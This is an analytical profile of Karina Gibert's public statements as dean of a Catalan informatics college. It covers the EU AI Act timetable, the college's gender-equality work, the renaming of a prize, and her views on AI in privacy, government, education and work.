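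The Act's timetable has become less certain since Gibert wrote about it. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and that year she expected it to be fully implemented in 2026. Under the original schedule, the bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

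In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The duties would then start by 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The outcome of the proposal is unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether the duties in the table already apply in late 2026.

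## What has she told the public about AI as an officer of the College?

Gibert has spoken about AI in public many times, usually with her College post listed beside her university ones. She doesn't present any of these opinions as the College's. No College press release, manifesto or consultation response taking a position on AI has turned up.

The bylines are the best guide to whom Gibert was speaking for. Her title as dean appears in her 2024 article for the CIDOB yearbook, on whether AI is a friend or an enemy, and in two 2025 interviews, one with Rybalchenko for the Andorran newspaper *El Periòdic* and one with Barcelona's city council. In the philosophy journal *Astrolabio*, also in 2025, she gave only her posts at UPC. It seems fairest to read all four as an expert's views, though in three of them she was also using the standing of her office.

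Her most recent views on record date from 2025. Her faculty listed her among its representatives at an industry gala in March 2026, and in May the faculty held an event to celebrate her medal from the Catalan parliament. According to FIB's *Tribute event to Professor Karina Gibert for the Medal of Honor* (2026), she gave a speech of thanks. There is no sign that she mentioned AI policy on either occasion.

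### What the College has said

Two College statements from her time as dean are on record, both from April 2025 and neither about AI. In the first, published by Enginyers Industrials de Catalunya (2025), the College joined other engineering and architecture colleges in asking the Catalan government to reconsider a decision affecting their sector and to help it grow and compete abroad instead.

The second is a tribute at La Nit, the annual gala that the College runs with the telecommunications engineers, where the College's board honoured Fernando Suárez, president of the General Council. According to CTTC's press release, *La 30a Nit de les Telecomunicacions i la Informàtica* (2025), the board honoured him partly for leading the drafting of a national code of ethics for the profession and the creation of a General Council seal for ethical companies. The press release is the best evidence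 so far that a national code exists, although it includes neither the code's text nor a date for it.

Gibert chaired the board and was one of Suárez's vice-presidents at the General Council, so she very likely agreed with the praise. But the press release doesn't quote her, and the board said nothing about whether the code covers AI.

### Why equality went together with ethics

The College's work on equality is better documented. No document explains why the College combined equality and ethics in one portfolio when Gibert took charge of it in 2020. It may have done so because she had already worked on both, but her own arguments suggest a better reason. She thinks technology designed without women works worse for women, so bringing women into the profession is partly a way of making AI fairer.

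The women's commission, donesCOEINF, is older than the portfolio. When Cambra de Barcelona (2018), the city's chamber of commerce, announced that Gibert had won a prize for women in technology, it described her as the commission's co-founder. She stayed in charge of it after her promotion, and in November 2023 she signed a talk on AI in science and engineering both as dean and as "President and founder of donesCOEINF".

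The commission did some of its work with other organisations. It coordinated a conference on women in technological professions for the Intercol·legial, an association of Catalan professional colleges, according to the social workers' college (TSCAT) in *Nova conferència del cicle Dones i professions col·legiades de la Intercol·legial*. The conference was part of a series based on a ten-point declaration on equity. The commission was also one of seven college groups behind the General Council's gender commission, according to FIB's *New CCII gender commission* (2022). The College also houses a women's branch of the ACM, an international association of computing professionals. Gibert and her UPC colleague Núria Castell asked to open the branch.

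The commission's most visible success was renaming a prize. La Nit includes an annual award for an outstanding chief information officer, the person who runs an organisation's computing. The award was named after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, until 2019. Since 2020 it has been named after Joan Clarke, a mathematician who worked with him, as a tribute to women's contribution to the sector. The gala's prize for social commitment is now named after Turing.

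Gibert told Bruguera in 2021 that the commission had secured the change. She gave it as an example of drawing attention to women whom history has ignored because the men on their teams took all the credit.

One of the seven winners from 2013 to 2019 was a woman, according to *Historial de los Premios Salvà i Campillo*. Three of the eight since then have been women, counting the 2026 winner in FIB's *31st Nit de les Telecomunicacions i la Informàtica*. These numbers are too small to show that the new name made any difference, and the change was probably meant to affect what people notice more than who wins.

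### Is staying out of technology a free choice?

In the same 2021 interview, Gibert answered a common objection to this kind of work, that women are free to study informatics and mostly prefer not to. She said that girls hear from their families, schools and the media that their role is to care for others. They get the same message from presents and advertisements, rarely see a famous woman technologist on television, and gradually lose interest in technology. She argued that a person who has been led to identify with a stereotype isn't choosing freely.

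Taken strictly, this argument would mean that hardly anyone chooses a career freely, because upbringing shapes everybody's preferences, including those of the boys who go into computing. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a choice is less free when the same pressure pushes most members of one group away from an option before they have tried it. That claim is enough to support what Gibert wants to do. She visits schools, promotes role models and supports women already in the profession so that they don't leave, and none of this forces a girl to study anything.

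Her evidence for the campaigns' success is weak. She said that the share of women among informatics engineering students had risen from 7% to 12% in three years, and took this as a sign that the campaigns were starting to work. They may have been, but a strong job market could have had the same effect, and she offered no comparison with places without campaigns.

She was more persuasive about barriers that appear after graduation. She said employers lose female candidates when they list every skill they would like instead of only the ones they need, because women tend to apply only when they meet 80% to 90% of the criteria, while men apply at 60%. She named no study for these figures. She also said that in twenty years nobody had asked her to sit on a panel examining a master's thesis. She called this a problem of invisibility and said volunteers do about 80% of the work of correcting it.

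One of her predictions has failed. She said all the international studies agreed that more than 85% of jobs would be in technology by 2025, and she therefore saw a risk that women would be shut out of the labour market within a few years. The gala organisers put the technology sector at 10% of Catalonia's economy in 2025, so 85% of jobs can't have been in it. She may have meant jobs that require digital skills, which would be more plausible, but a woman wouldn't need a technology degree to get one of those. The case for more women in the profession doesn't depend on the prediction, because their absence from the teams that design credit or hiring systems would matter however many people those teams employ.

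### Data, government and regulation

The yearbook article is the broadest of the texts she signed as dean. It covers six debates about AI: the need for massive data, privacy, bias, public administration, regulation and jobs.

Gibert denies that AI always needs massive data. Clinical trials, for example, use as few participants as possible for ethical reasons. She also asks why a smartwatch should record its wearer's temperature every five seconds when fevers are rare. The normal readings contain almost no useful information but still take up computing time, storage and energy. She wants new ways to represent data that leave out the uninformative part and keep the rest usable. This is a more practical response to AI's energy use than her later complaint about people playing with ChatGPT, because an engineer can act on it when designing a system.

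On privacy, she says that almost anything was allowed in the sector's early years, and that companies used personal data to target marketing in ways that came close to manipulation. She also worries that someone could identify people in supposedly anonymous data by combining, say, health and housing records, which is a well-known weakness of anonymisation. She is less reliable on the law. She writes that Spain's 2018 data protection law bans the use of personal data without consent, but European law allows several other grounds, such as a contract or a legal obligation. Readers who relied on her article would expect to be asked for permission much more often than the law requires.

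She has warned most consistently about profiling. In 2021 she described a free app that gives healthy-living advice while the company behind it builds a profile of the user. The company might use the profile for slanted advertising, or an employer or insurer might use it to turn the person down. The app is a good example to give the public, because the harm comes from a later use of the data that the user never had in mind when installing it. In 2024 she objected to American firms selling psychological profiles to other companies, such as life insurers, and in 2025 she mentioned models that predict who will be a good customer for a mortgage or insurance.

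She is much more trusting of government. She writes that people fear practices such as China's social credit system, but that Europe leads in preventing them. She adds that the Catalan administration is committed to working better, for example in managing social benefits. In her view, government must get citizens to see it more as a guarantor of their welfare than as an inspector.

This is the weakest part of the article. People who fear that an algorithm will wrongly stop their benefits need a way to challenge the decision, and improving the government's image won't give them one. Gibert helped to write the Catalan AI strategy and sits on the government's data ethics committee, so she isn't a detached judge of the government's commitment. When the Ajuntament de Barcelona asked her for examples of the strategy's benefits, she mentioned projects on antibiotics in livestock, traffic, and distributing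 the city's shared bicycles. These sound useful, but none of them involves a decision about a particular person's rights.

She takes a middle position on regulation. She complains about the lack of rules when AI was first developing, and in the yearbook she praises Europe's approach. But she also says that the rules and ethical recommendations raise development costs, delay products and hurt small companies most. She adds that applications trained only on data from people who consented will probably be less accurate, which could well be true, since people who consent may differ from those who don't. She asks for "new formulas" to reduce the burden but doesn't say what they would be. The closest thing to one in her later interview is the free technical advice and subsidised trials that the Catalan strategy offers small firms, though she presents these as help with adopting AI, not with complying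 with the law.

Her expectation that the AI Act would be fully implemented in 2026 also looked optimistic for Spain, which was slow to prepare for enforcement. In November 2025, ACCIÓ, the Catalan government's business agency, told companies that the Spanish supervisor, AESIA, still had no rules on penalties and no budget of its own (*Q&A Sessió*, 2025).

### Education

In the *El Periòdic* interview, Gibert called for turning the education system "upside down to its core" to produce more cultured and ethical citizens. She argued that schools can't keep students away from generative AI and that, in her experience, bans have never led to good results. She therefore wants schools to change how they assess students. Students who hand in a paper should also present it and defend what they included and left out.

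She gave parents similar advice. They should accept that children will ask ChatGPT to solve maths problems, then get them to study why the solution works and try the problem again without looking. For written assignments, children should check the answer against other sources and learn to spot false information. She cares most that children want to learn, not just to pass an exam.

The advice on assessment is sensible, because a conversation quickly shows whether a student understands a paper. But a conversation takes far more of a teacher's time than marking the paper, and she didn't say where that time would come from. AI might free it up, since she also wants systems that follow each student's progress, grade online work and give feedback. The AI Act treats systems that evaluate students as high-risk, and a grading model can be biased in the same way she describes for credit models, but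 she was less careful here than elsewhere and didn't mention the danger.

When Rybalchenko asked whether people could lose control of education to AI, Gibert replied that every student should have intelligent tools suited to them, then discussed the needs of gifted children who get bored in class. She never really answered the question. Her proposals would probably make students more honest and more critical, but she didn't explain how they would make students more ethical in general.

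### Work

Gibert gave the city council a practical reason for companies to use AI to relieve their staff rather than dismiss them. Workforces are too small in every sector, she said, so a company that dismisses people leaves the rest as stressed as before. It would do better to let staff use the time AI saves to improve their work and look after customers and colleagues. She compared AI to the washing machine, which took over hours of hard work and left women time for other things. With AI, a doctor could spend less time on forms and more with the patient. In the yearbook, she had suggested that workers could use some of the time saved to test future AI tools properly, which would help with the poor testing she complains about.

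A company whose competitors cut staff and then prices may have less choice than she implies. She also gave no evidence that every sector is short of workers. In any sector that isn't, her argument that layoffs are bad for the company is weaker, leaving only the moral argument.

Her view of who is at risk seems to have changed. In 2024 she wanted companies to retrain the workers who were least prepared. By May 2025 she was "not currently concerned" that large groups would be left behind because they couldn't adapt, since anyone can talk to generative AI in ordinary language. That makes AI easier to use, but it doesn't protect people whose work AI can do. Her description of AI as an assistant for heavy, repetitive tasks also quickly became outdated. AI agents can now complete long programming jobs with little help, so the question of what to do with the time saved applies to her own profession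 too.

### Democracy, and the risks she leaves out

Democracy hardly comes up in the texts she signed as dean, but it is in the title of the *Astrolabio* article, "Artificial Intelligence, Social Impact and Democratic Risks". The article's references include work on deepfakes, on the "filter bubble" that personalised news can create, and on Cambridge Analytica, the company that used Facebook data to target American voters in 2016. She is probably worried about political manipulation, but a bibliography can't show what she concludes.

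An earlier government report, ACCIÓ's *La intel·ligència artificial a Catalunya* (2024), also lists fake news that endangers political regimes among the challenges of AI, along with cybersecurity and geopolitics. The report is credited to the applied AI centre CIDAI and to Gibert, and is not a College publication.

In the yearbook article and the three interviews, the risks she stresses are bias, profiling, wasted energy and badly managed changes at work. She doesn't discuss autonomous weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks, or systems that act against their developers' intentions. The interviews are weak evidence of her priorities, because the journalists asked mostly about women, schools and working hours. The yearbook article is better evidence, because she seems to have chosen its six debates herself. She comes closest to the subject of control there, when she cites the European principle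 that AI should have no agency, but she applies it only to jobs.
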